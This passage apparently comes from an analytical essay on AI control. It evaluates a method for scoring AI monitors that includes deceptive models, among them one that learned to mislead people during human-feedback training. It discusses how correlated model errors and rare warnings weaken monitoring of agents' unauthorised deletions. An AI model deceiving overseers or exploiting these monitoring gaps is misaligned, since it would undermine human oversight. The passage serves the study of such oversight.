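Qiu and colleagues considered the related objection that their method might just reward answers resembling the majority's. They repeated the test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three models from different developers, and again found that weaker experts did better. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on an honest majority of identical models. But it is weaker evidence about mistakes that the honest models share, and models from different developers share many. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Adding a monitor from another developer might therefore do little to expose a shared shortcut. A few cases with known answers, such as long runs that the overseer knows to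 be harmless, would expose it better.

Most of the deceptive models in these experiments had instructions to give false but convincing answers. Because this could seem artificial, Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, and found a similar pattern. But all the models were answering questions rather than warning about another system's conduct. The method worked best in subjects that depend on reasoning. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, almost zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Deciding whether a user had authorised a deletion may depend more on knowing the circumstances than on reasoning, so good results in mathematics are weak evidence that the method would work for warnings about unauthorised deletions.

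Warnings are also rare, which weakens the incentive to be honest. In the example where 1% of runs are bad, an honest monitor would average only about 0.006 per run, so distinguishing its score from luck would take a great many runs. An overseer could instead score monitors only on runs that a separate filter had flagged. If 15% of those were bad and the monitors' errors were independent of the filter's, the average would rise to about 0.16. But the monitors would earn nothing for finding misbehaviour that the filter had missed.
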